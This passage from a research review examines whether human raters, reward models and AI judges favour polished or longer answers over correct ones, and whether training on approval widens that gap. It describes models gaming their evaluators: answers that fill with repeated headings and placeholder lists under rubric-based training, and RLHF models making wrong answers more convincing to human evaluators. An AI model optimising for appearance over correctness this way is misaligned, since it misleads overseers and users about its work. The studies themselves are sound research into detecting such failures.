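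People approved wrong answers rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where checking is generally straightforward. This fits the rater model, in which easier checking leads to fewer false approvals.

People could recognise the hard questions as hard, yet they did not reject more answers to them. In the rater model, someone who expects poor answers to hard questions should start from a lower value. Starting at −2 instead of 0 lowers the estimate for the hard check in the first table from +0.78 to −0.11, so the rater rejects the answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people don't use their sense of difficulty enough to make up for the growing number of errors.

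This experiment varied difficulty but not fluency. Many of the answers were also too short to have much style, so people may have accepted them because they trusted the model or couldn't check them, rather than because the writing impressed them. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and most were not experts in the subjects. A chemist would presumably have caught more of the chemistry errors.

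### Doctors and false abstracts

Expertise offered little protection against well-written false claims in a small study of hospital doctors. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery, from four German hospitals, each rated four medical abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the other half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations.

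| | Accurate abstracts | False abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 40 | 40 |
| Doctor would act on the abstract | 31 (78%) | 23 (58%) |
| Average rating for accuracy | 3.15 | 2.88 |
| Average rating for structure | 3.23 | 3.20 |
| Average rating for grammar | 3.40 | 3.43 |

If an intention to act counts as approval, the false approval rate was 58%. The doctors approved 68% of the abstracts, but only 50% were accurate, so the approval gap was about 18 percentage points. When a doctor intended to act, the claim was true 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from picking abstracts at random.

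The doctors may still have had some ability to tell accurate abstracts from false ones. They were 1.35 times as likely to say they would act on an accurate abstract as on a false one, though they were answering a survey rather than treating patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, which is consistent with either no ability or a moderate one. Twenty doctors giving four ratings each is too small a sample to tell which.

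Yesil attributes the result to polished writing, but the study does not establish this. It varied whether the claims were true, not how well the abstracts read or how hard they were to check. It included no badly written version of the same false claim for comparison.

The ratings don't settle the question either. Doctors rated the abstracts they would act on higher for accuracy, precision and structure. Good structure may have persuaded them, or they may have rated the structure generously because they already believed the claim. Grammar ratings did not differ between these abstracts and the rest. This is little evidence about the effect of good grammar, because nearly all text from a model like GPT-5 is grammatical. It does suggest that once the writing is good, small differences in grammar don't determine whether an expert accepts it.

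### A conversational manner

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar came closer to isolating a surface quality when they tested how a chatbot's conversational manner affects trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying answers helped make users more sceptical.

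The researchers' explanation is that people tend to assume machines lack human intuition and judgment, and a personable chatbot weakens that assumption. Sundar adds that a conversational answer is so specific to the user's question that it seems tailor-made. Their explanation does not rest on ease of reading, so people may approve of a conversational tone for different reasons than they approve of clear prose, though neither makes a claim true.

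The finding concerns the chatbot's tone, which is different from the fluency of its sentences. As McVerry describes it, the experiment does not show whether a conversational tone misleads people more when the facts are hard to check. The benefit from verification tools is at least consistent with the rater model, in which style has less influence when answers are easier to check.

### People who stop saying "I don't know"

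A reader who can't check an answer can admit to not knowing instead of accepting it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, that tested whether people still do this when an AI system offers an answer.

All five used the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that web pages rarely mention, so that a language model would probably invent them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted "I don't know", blank responses and random typing as declining, but counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer.

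In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, while participants who could consult it declined 6%. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers from the same model. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The third experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Among those with no money at stake, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it. But participants with AI answered 10% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% without it. Some of those with AI must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

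Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on advice, in which people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. They suggest that a fluent answer may lower people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. But they also list other possible explanations: people may simply trust AI, or having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit to one.

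The experiments cannot separate these explanations because they did not vary how well the advice read or how difficult the questions were. They varied access to AI, and three also varied payment. An experiment on fluency would also need a group that received the same wrong answers in awkward prose.

Participants who were used to current AI models had some reason to trust the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but the participants had no way of knowing that someone had picked questions on which it would fail. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Reber and Unkelbach make a similar point about readers, who have reason to trust ease when most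 statements are true. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

### The effect of paying for accuracy

If people accept wrong answers because they have no reason to care, paying them to be right should make them accept fewer. In the last three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the fourth experiment, they saw a reminder of this before every question. The table gives that experiment's results, with the share of wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

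| | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Paid participants relied on AI less than unpaid ones. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined more often and gave more correct answers. But they were still wrong on about three-quarters of the questions, more than twice as often as paid participants without AI. At these rates, a paid participant would lose about 6 cents a question with AI and half a cent without it.

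Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. The results did not support the second prediction. In the fourth experiment, payment raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. It was also not significant in the other two experiments with payment.

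The payment rule suggests one reason why money did not help more. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so they could expect to gain by answering whenever their chance of being right was above one half. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of about 74 out of 100. If they took that as their chance of being right, answering was sensible, and their mistake was being too confident. Payment can make people more careful about acting on a doubt, but it has less effect when they have little doubt. This can't be the whole explanation, since paid participants without AI reported an average confidence of only 38 and still answered about four questions in five.

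The final experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now place AI summaries above their results. Without payment, participants who saw the advice declined 1% of the questions and got 7% right. Payment raised the share declined to 7% and the share right to 14%. Participants without AI got 27% right whether or not they had money at stake, so payment seems to have improved accuracy mainly by leading people to override bad advice. The researchers did not record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere, so it's unclear how they overrode it.

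Ten cents is a small sum, and a doctor or lawyer who risks a career might check much more carefully. But Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether an AI assistant answered correctly. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

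## Do reward models and AI judges also favour style over correctness?

Most reward models from 2024 chose a longer or better-formatted wrong answer over a correct one more than half the time. Some newer systems rarely make this mistake. AI judges vary just as widely, and some also give generous marks to flawed answers that have no polish.

### Nine comparisons from one question

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-BENCH*, a test that separates the influence of style from that of content. Its roughly 1,330 prompts cover general chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt comes with a correct answer and a wrong one. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both, so neither answer comes from a stronger model.

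For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until it had produced both a right and a wrong solution. They checked the solutions with reference answers and unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). For chat, they had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer. For safety, the right response is to refuse a dangerous request, or to answer one that only sounds dangerous.

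The original answers are detailed and use Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a plain version, then summarised that to make a concise one. Pairing each of the three versions of the right answer with each of the three versions of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups.

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
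|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

"Hard" here means that the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, regardless of how difficult the question is. A simple factual question can therefore be part of a Hard comparison.

A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same in all three groups. One that rated answers only on style would score 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and, by chance, about 50% on Normal. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so the average alone can't reveal the bias.

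In one example, a reward model scored two answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until somebody looks. The correct answer, which called this quantum superposition, scored 4.48, and the wrong answer, which called it quantum entanglement, scored 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

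Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows the results of the one with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Mathematics | 88% | 66% | 28% |
| Code | 76% | 57% | 31% |
| Safety: answering harmless requests | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Safety: refusing harmful requests | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Overall | 89% | 75% | 47% |

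When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the leading model of 2024 picked it about two-thirds of the time in chat, mathematics and code.

### Where the preference comes from

People slightly favour longer answers in the comparisons used to train reward models. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the comparisons in open preference datasets. A longer answer may be more complete, so this tendency isn't necessarily a mistake. But reward models trained on such data strongly favour longer answers.

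The choice of training data matters a lot. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models of the same design, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different source.

| Source of the preferences | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |
| Nectar | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |

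HH-RLHF is a collection of human choices that Anthropic published, Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites, and Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors vote between two chatbots. Reward models that are about equally good at spotting errors can differ greatly in how much they favour style. The four models are within about 7 points of one another on Normal comparisons, where style is equal, but the gap between Easy and Hard ranges from 16 points to more than 71.

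A few models have the opposite preference. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, so it tended to favour the plainer answer. Reward models evidently learn to prefer elaborate style only under some kinds of training.

### Scores since 2024

The strongest model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from the same series as the 2024 leader, scored 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard. Its developers attribute the improvement largely to better preference data, which people and AI systems selected together from 40 million comparisons.

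*Open Rubric System* (2026) reaches a similar level without training a judge. An ordinary language model lists the differences between the two answers, writes criteria that address those differences, and then compares the answers. It does this with the answers in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two verdicts agree. Using this method, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averaged 93.0% on RM-Bench. Its Hard score must be at least 79%, because a lower score would bring the average below 93.0% even with perfect scores on Easy and Normal.

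The method also helps small models. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the average was 92.4%, compared with 82.6% for a Skywork reward model built on the same model. The tendency to favour style therefore depends partly on how developers ask for the verdict, not only on what the model can detect.

Not all reward models score highly, however. *RM-OPD* (2026) compares reward models with 7 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Most of them scored between 50% and 59% on the code questions in RM-Bench, against 78% to 97% on safety. One scored 91% in mathematics but only about 61% in code. These averages cover all nine comparisons, so they don't show how much style contributes to the low code scores.

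RM-Bench also varies style only in length and formatting, so a good result doesn't rule out other biases. Wang and colleagues cite work by Fein and colleagues (2026), who found persistent biases in five reward models, including some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. These biases included favouring agreement with the user and favouring the style of particular language models.

### Taking the bias out of a reward model

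Wang and colleagues tried to remove the style bias from a reward model without collecting new preferences. They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 74,508 comparisons. Then they estimated how much giving each comparison slightly more weight would change the model's errors on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard groups.

From these estimates they calculated a new weight for every comparison,

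ρ = 1 + α × s,

where s measures how far the comparison would push the model in the desired direction and α sets the strength of the change. The desired direction was fewer errors on Hard and more on Easy, since a model that stops relying on style loses the help it gets from style on Easy comparisons. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for these comparisons the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Finally, they trained the model again with the new weights.

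| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Average | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, but the average hardly changed. The Normal score, the best of the three measures of whether the model can spot an error, fell slightly. The new weights made the model less dependent on style but no better at recognising a correct answer.

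The overall figures also combine subjects with very different results. The gap between Easy and Hard disappeared in chat, where the model scored 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, but the code scores barely changed and were still 73% on Easy and 29% on Hard.

On harmless requests that only sound dangerous, the Easy score fell from 96% to 52%. The right response to these requests is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, so a model that has learned to mark down long answers may start to score refusals higher. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. The new weights had reduced the influence of these comparisons, and restoring their normal weight reversed about two-thirds of the drop.

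A second set of weights, with separate targets for each subject, avoided the collapse and raised the Hard score by 10 points. But it lowered the score on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points, while the first set lowered it by 1.4. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure success.

Wang and colleagues compare their results with SteerRM, a method from other researchers that needs no retraining. It suppresses the parts of a reward model's internal activity that respond to formatting. Its best reported gains on Hard comparisons are 10 to 13 points.

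### Judges and objective labels

If people and AI judges both favour long answers, a biased judge will look accurate when developers test how often it agrees with people. Testing it against labels based on facts avoids this problem, as long as the correct answers don't also share a recognisable style.

In RewardBench, an older test for reward models, style can reveal which answer is the preferred one. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the preferred answers to the test's mathematics questions often put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "Answer". A reward model could choose correctly by recognising the box without following the mathematics.

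JudgeBench avoids such clues by drawing both answers in a pair from the same model. One answer is objectively right and the other wrong, on questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 350 of these pairs, written by GPT-4o. As a judge, GPT-4o picked the right answer 61% of the time on knowledge questions and 63% on reasoning questions, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85% and 94%.

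Li and colleagues also swapped the order of the answers and counted a judge as right only if it chose correctly both times. GPT-4o did so for 51% of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 87%. A judge that guessed independently each time would get 25%, and one that always preferred the first answer would get 0%.

GPT-4o had answered the questions in these pairs both rightly and wrongly, so they were close to the limit of its ability. That difficulty alone could explain its low scores as a judge, without any preference for style. Better judges have since appeared. *Open Rubric System* reports 93.3% on JudgeBench with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

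JudgeBench-Pro is a version of JudgeBench with added features meant to trigger judges' biases. GPT-4o chose the correct answer in both orders for only 11% of its pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66% to 16%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell much less, from 87% to 71%. A judge's performance on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how easily presentation can mislead it.

LLMBar applies the same principle to following instructions. Each of its 419 pairs is labelled by which answer does what the instruction asks, so a judge that chooses the other answer has made an error rather than shown a different taste. In the adversarial subsets, superficial features make the worse answer attractive.

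### Polished and padded errors

To change content and presentation separately, Li and colleagues built their own test from 2,092 questions in medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Each has a correct answer and a rival with one planted error, written by GPT-4o. There are four kinds of error, in equal numbers:

- a fabricated fact, such as an invented statistic
- a reversed logical relation, such as cause and effect the wrong way round
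- an overclaim, which turns a hedged statement into an absolute one
- an omission, which deletes an essential condition, such as a reason not to give a drug

Each pair has a plain, a polished and a padded version. Polishing makes the wording more formal and authoritative but keeps the length within 20% of the original. Padding roughly doubles the length of the wrong answer and leaves the right answer unchanged.

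The table gives the share of pairs for which a judge was right on both the plain and altered versions. The difficult subset consists of 245 questions on which at least one of the seven judges had made a mistake.

| Judge | Polished, full set | Padded, full set | Polished, difficult subset | Padded, difficult subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% | 77.5% | 70.6% |
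| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% | 71.4% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 64.0% | 73.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most measures, including polish, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 90% on padding. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 4.5% of pairs after polishing and on 33% after padding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 5% and 6%.

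These judges were therefore much more sensitive to length than to formal wording. But padding may both make the wrong answer look more thorough and make the error harder to find by surrounding it with more text. A fairer test of length alone would pad the right answer too.

The way Li and colleagues chose the questions for the difficult subset exaggerates the differences on it. Judges' mistakes on the full set helped determine which questions were selected, so a judge that made many mistakes was bound to do badly on the subset. The drop from the full set to the subset therefore can't be used to measure how difficulty affects a judge.

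Li and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro build a second difficult set, with 139 questions chosen without regard to the judges' mistakes. In this set, the right answer contains a minor flaw, and the wrong answer gains one or two correct statements but keeps its planted error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again the best judge overall. It chose correctly in 76% of all pairs, but in only 37% of the pairs with an omission. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, among the three weakest judges overall, did best on omissions, with 57% and 52%.

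There were only 30 omission pairs, so the individual figures are uncertain. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse on omissions in the full set, scoring 86% on them and 97% or more on other errors. This may be because a careful judge notices a small flaw in the right answer but misses that the wrong one leaves out a condition. An answer without its exceptions can also read more cleanly, though the study did not test whether that influenced the verdicts.

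The scores also depend on the source of the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new wrong answers to 200 of the questions, all seven judges did worse, by up to 40 points on fabricated facts, although an automatic check had rated the new errors about as subtle as the originals. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that stronger models' errors were harder to catch, so a judge that looks reliable today may become less reliable as the models it grades improve.

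### Generous marks for rough work

Judges can be too lenient even when an answer is badly presented. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten exam solutions to 14 problems from high-school students and converted them to text. Four AI judges marked them using a reference solution and a marking scheme.

The two best judges, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro, were at least two points away from the expert's mark on 26% and 29% of the solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 was that far off on 49%. A second person marked 50 of the solutions and was always within two points of the expert, so an unclear marking scheme can't explain the judges' errors.

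Mao and colleagues describe four cases in detail, all from Gemini 3 Pro and all involving marks that were too high.

| Problem | Expert's mark (out of 14) | Gemini 3 Pro's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric function | 2 | 11 |
| Sequence, incomplete solution | 1 | 7 |
| Triangle, missing steps | 9 | 14 |
| Sequence, incomplete proof | 5 | 10 |

In the first case, the student made an algebra mistake at the start and then worked with the wrong function. The judge found the mistake, called it a major error, and still gave most of the marks for the later steps. In the triangle problem, the student stated the lengths of the sides without deriving them. The judge assumed the student had done the missing algebra and gave full marks.

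The judge also named the errors in the incomplete proof but deducted too little for them. A developer who reads only the written explanation might conclude that such a judge is reliable, since it found the errors. But a training program or leaderboard uses the mark, which was too high.

The researchers picked these cases as illustrations and don't report how often each judge marked too high rather than too low. But among 64 solutions where Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off, the most common problem (26 cases) was disagreement over how heavily to penalise a mistake. The judge often gave credit for later work that the human marker considered worthless.

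The students' solutions were rough, so polish can't have caused this generosity. Mao and colleagues also took 72 solutions that the judge had marked inaccurately and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping their reasoning. The judge was still at least two points off on 89% of them. Some of the other 11% might have been marked more accurately the second time even without the rewrite, because the researchers had chosen solutions with unusually large marking errors.

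Clearer instructions did not solve the problem either. Asking Gemini 3 Pro to verify the solution before marking it raised the share of large errors from 29% to 35%. The same judges were more accurate on solutions written by language models for the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro made large errors on only 13% of those. Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied and less predictable mistakes. An AI judge that performs well on machine-written text may therefore be less reliable on human work.

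### When style and difficulty combine

A test for style bias has to change the presentation and keep the content the same. The gap between Easy and Hard on RM-Bench and the verdicts that changed after padding both come from such tests, although the padding may also have buried errors. Polishing had only a small effect, and restyling did not correct the exam marks. Both results are evidence against a general bias towards good presentation.

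Even when style is equal, judges are less accurate when correctness is harder to check. The 2024 leader's Normal score was 99% on refusing harmful requests but 57% on code. Scoring correctness separately also doesn't help if the model can't tell which answer is correct. Liu and colleagues examined Nemotron-4 340B, a reward model that scores correctness separately from length, and found that its correctness scores separated right from wrong answers in safety but overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

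The two can also combine. Suppose that a reward model sees the advantage of the right answer with a strength m, adds a bonus b to the more elaborate answer, and makes random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its accuracy is then

- Φ(m + b) on Easy
- Φ(m) on Normal
- Φ(m − b) on Hard

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x. The table uses invented values of m and keeps the bonus for style at b = 1 throughout.

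| How well the model sees the error | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly (m = 2.5) | Over 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Moderately (m = 1) | 98% | 84% | 50% |
| Barely (m = 0.25) | 89% | 60% | 23% |

The same preference for style does much more harm when errors are subtle than when they are obvious. The gap between Easy and Hard grows from 7 points to 67, even though style has the same weight in each row. A wider gap on difficult material therefore does not prove that a model gives style more weight there.

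The 2024 leader's results follow this general pattern, but a constant bonus doesn't fit them completely. Its Easy and Hard scores imply a bonus of about 1.0 in chat, 0.9 in mathematics and 0.6 in code, but only 0.3 for answering harmless requests and 0.2 for refusing harmful ones. Style seems to have both counted for less and caused fewer errors in safety, where right and wrong are easiest to tell apart. This matches the rater model for human readers, which predicts that an evaluator with a reliable check should give less weight to style.

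The low figure for code probably has another cause, which is that the formatted and concise answers differ less in style. The formatted version of a right answer is only about a third longer than the concise one in code, but more than ten times as long in chat. This can't explain the results in safety, where the formatted version is about 15 times as long.

Comparing subjects is still a weak test, because refusals and computer programs differ in much more than difficulty. Comparing evaluators on the same questions is better. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 90% on Easy, 78% on Normal and 55% on Hard. The 8-billion-parameter model, also built on a Qwen3 model, scored 92%, 86% and 70%. The larger model was better at spotting errors, and most of its advantage appeared when the wrong answer had the favoured style. By the same calculation, its bonus for style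 was about a quarter smaller, but this estimate is rough because it pools all the subjects.

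## Does training on approval make the gap wider?

Training on approval improves the qualities the evaluator can detect. The model learns to make fewer errors if the evaluator can spot them, but if the evaluator mostly notices how well the output is written, the model may only learn to produce answers that look right, and the approval gap widens. Researchers have obtained both results on the same reading-comprehension task with different set-ups.

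### Choosing the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to optimise for approval is to have a model write 16 answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. RLHF also favours answers with high reward, but it changes the model itself instead of filtering its answers.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Surface quality s and correctness c each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, ρ, is −0.2, so better-looking answers tend to be slightly less correct. The reward is

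r = s + b × c,

where b is how well the evaluator can check correctness. It plays much the same part as the reliability of the check in the rater model for human readers.

The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the answer with the highest reward therefore shifts each property by 1.77 times its correlation with the reward:

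- shift in s = 1.77 × (1 + bρ) / √(1 + b² + 2bρ)
- shift in c = 1.77 × (b + ρ) / √(1 + b² + 2bρ)

| | Easy to check (b = 1, ρ = −0.2) | Hard to check (b = 0.1, ρ = −0.2) | Hard to check, no correlation (b = 0.1, ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface quality | +1.12 | +1.76 | +1.76 |
| Correctness | +1.12 | −0.18 | +0.18 |

When answers are easy to check, apparent quality and correctness improve equally. When they are hard to check, the chosen answer looks far better than a random one but is slightly less correct.

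The negative correlation causes that loss. With no correlation, even a very weak check makes the chosen answer slightly more correct. Correctness falls only if b is smaller than the size of the negative correlation, which is 0.2 here. Difficulty in checking answers is therefore enough to make appearance improve much more than correctness. For correctness to fall, as the strong form requires, better-looking answers must also tend to be less correct.

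Selecting from more draws produces more of whatever the reward favours. The best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. When output is hard to check, and with the negative correlation, surface quality would gain 3.22 standard deviations and correctness would lose 0.33.

### Rewards that help at first

In this example, correctness keeps moving in the same direction as the developer samples more answers. In practice it may rise first and then fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible outputs for a prompt. Two have a probability of 49% each and a true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6, respectively. The third has a probability of 2% and a true acceptability of 0.4, but a flaw in the reward gives it the highest score.

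The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks reliable in ordinary use. Picking the best of several outputs gives the following results.

| Outputs sampled | Chance that the bad output wins | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.40 |

With the same model and reward, a developer who picks the highest-reward output from four samples gets better answers than one who takes a single sample, but picking from 64 gives much worse answers. This is reward over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising after true quality has started to fall.

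A flawed reward does harm when its errors favour particular outputs, such as those with a certain style. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper also cites a prompt change that raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The explanations had copied the expected wording, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

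In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall in language models, using a large reward model in place of human judgment. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer kind of training, in which an AI judge marks each answer against a list of criteria. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the model's answers to questions from a different dataset.

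On hard medical questions, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On research questions in science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the maximum length.

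This comes close to the strong form, since the answers gained visible structure and lost content. However, the "true" score came from another AI model. A constant bias in that model could not explain why the score rose and then fell, but the model's errors might have changed as the answers did.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on a template to satisfy any one of them. With about half of the criteria hidden, the average science score late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. In medicine, the pass rate for taking the patient's context into account rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, while the pass rate for communication hardly changed (35.4% to 35.9%). Ordinary training had evidently harmed content more than communication. Even with the method, the science score fell 16 points from its peak,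 compared with 21.5 points without it.

The amount of feedback also limits how far training can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread in true quality between answers, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. The smaller of the two terms determines the bound, so once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation cannot raise the bound and risks exploiting errors in the reward.

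Feedback also has steeply diminishing returns. Because the second term grows with the logarithm of M, doubling the bound means raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the results fitted it closely.

Their theory assumes that evaluators make random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A shared preference, such as one for longer answers, doesn't cancel out, so a reward model trained on more comparisons will learn it more accurately.

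### People judging models before and after training

All of these experiments used automatic scores instead of human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF also makes wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators.

The first task, QuALITY, consists of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The second task, APPS, consists of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

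For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with two reward models, one based on human judgments of arguments about similar questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one human and another.

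Then 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering judged the QuALITY answers, and 10 students with experience in Python judged the programs. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The QuALITY evaluators could read the passage, and the programmers could run the code with their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

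| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, so the approval gap widened by about as much as approval rose. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

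The false approval rate is the better measure of how convincing the errors were. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 points for QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for APPS. Wrong outputs were therefore harder to reject after training, at least under these time limits.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the increase in evaluators' errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes for QuALITY answers both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540 before training). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the set-up, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

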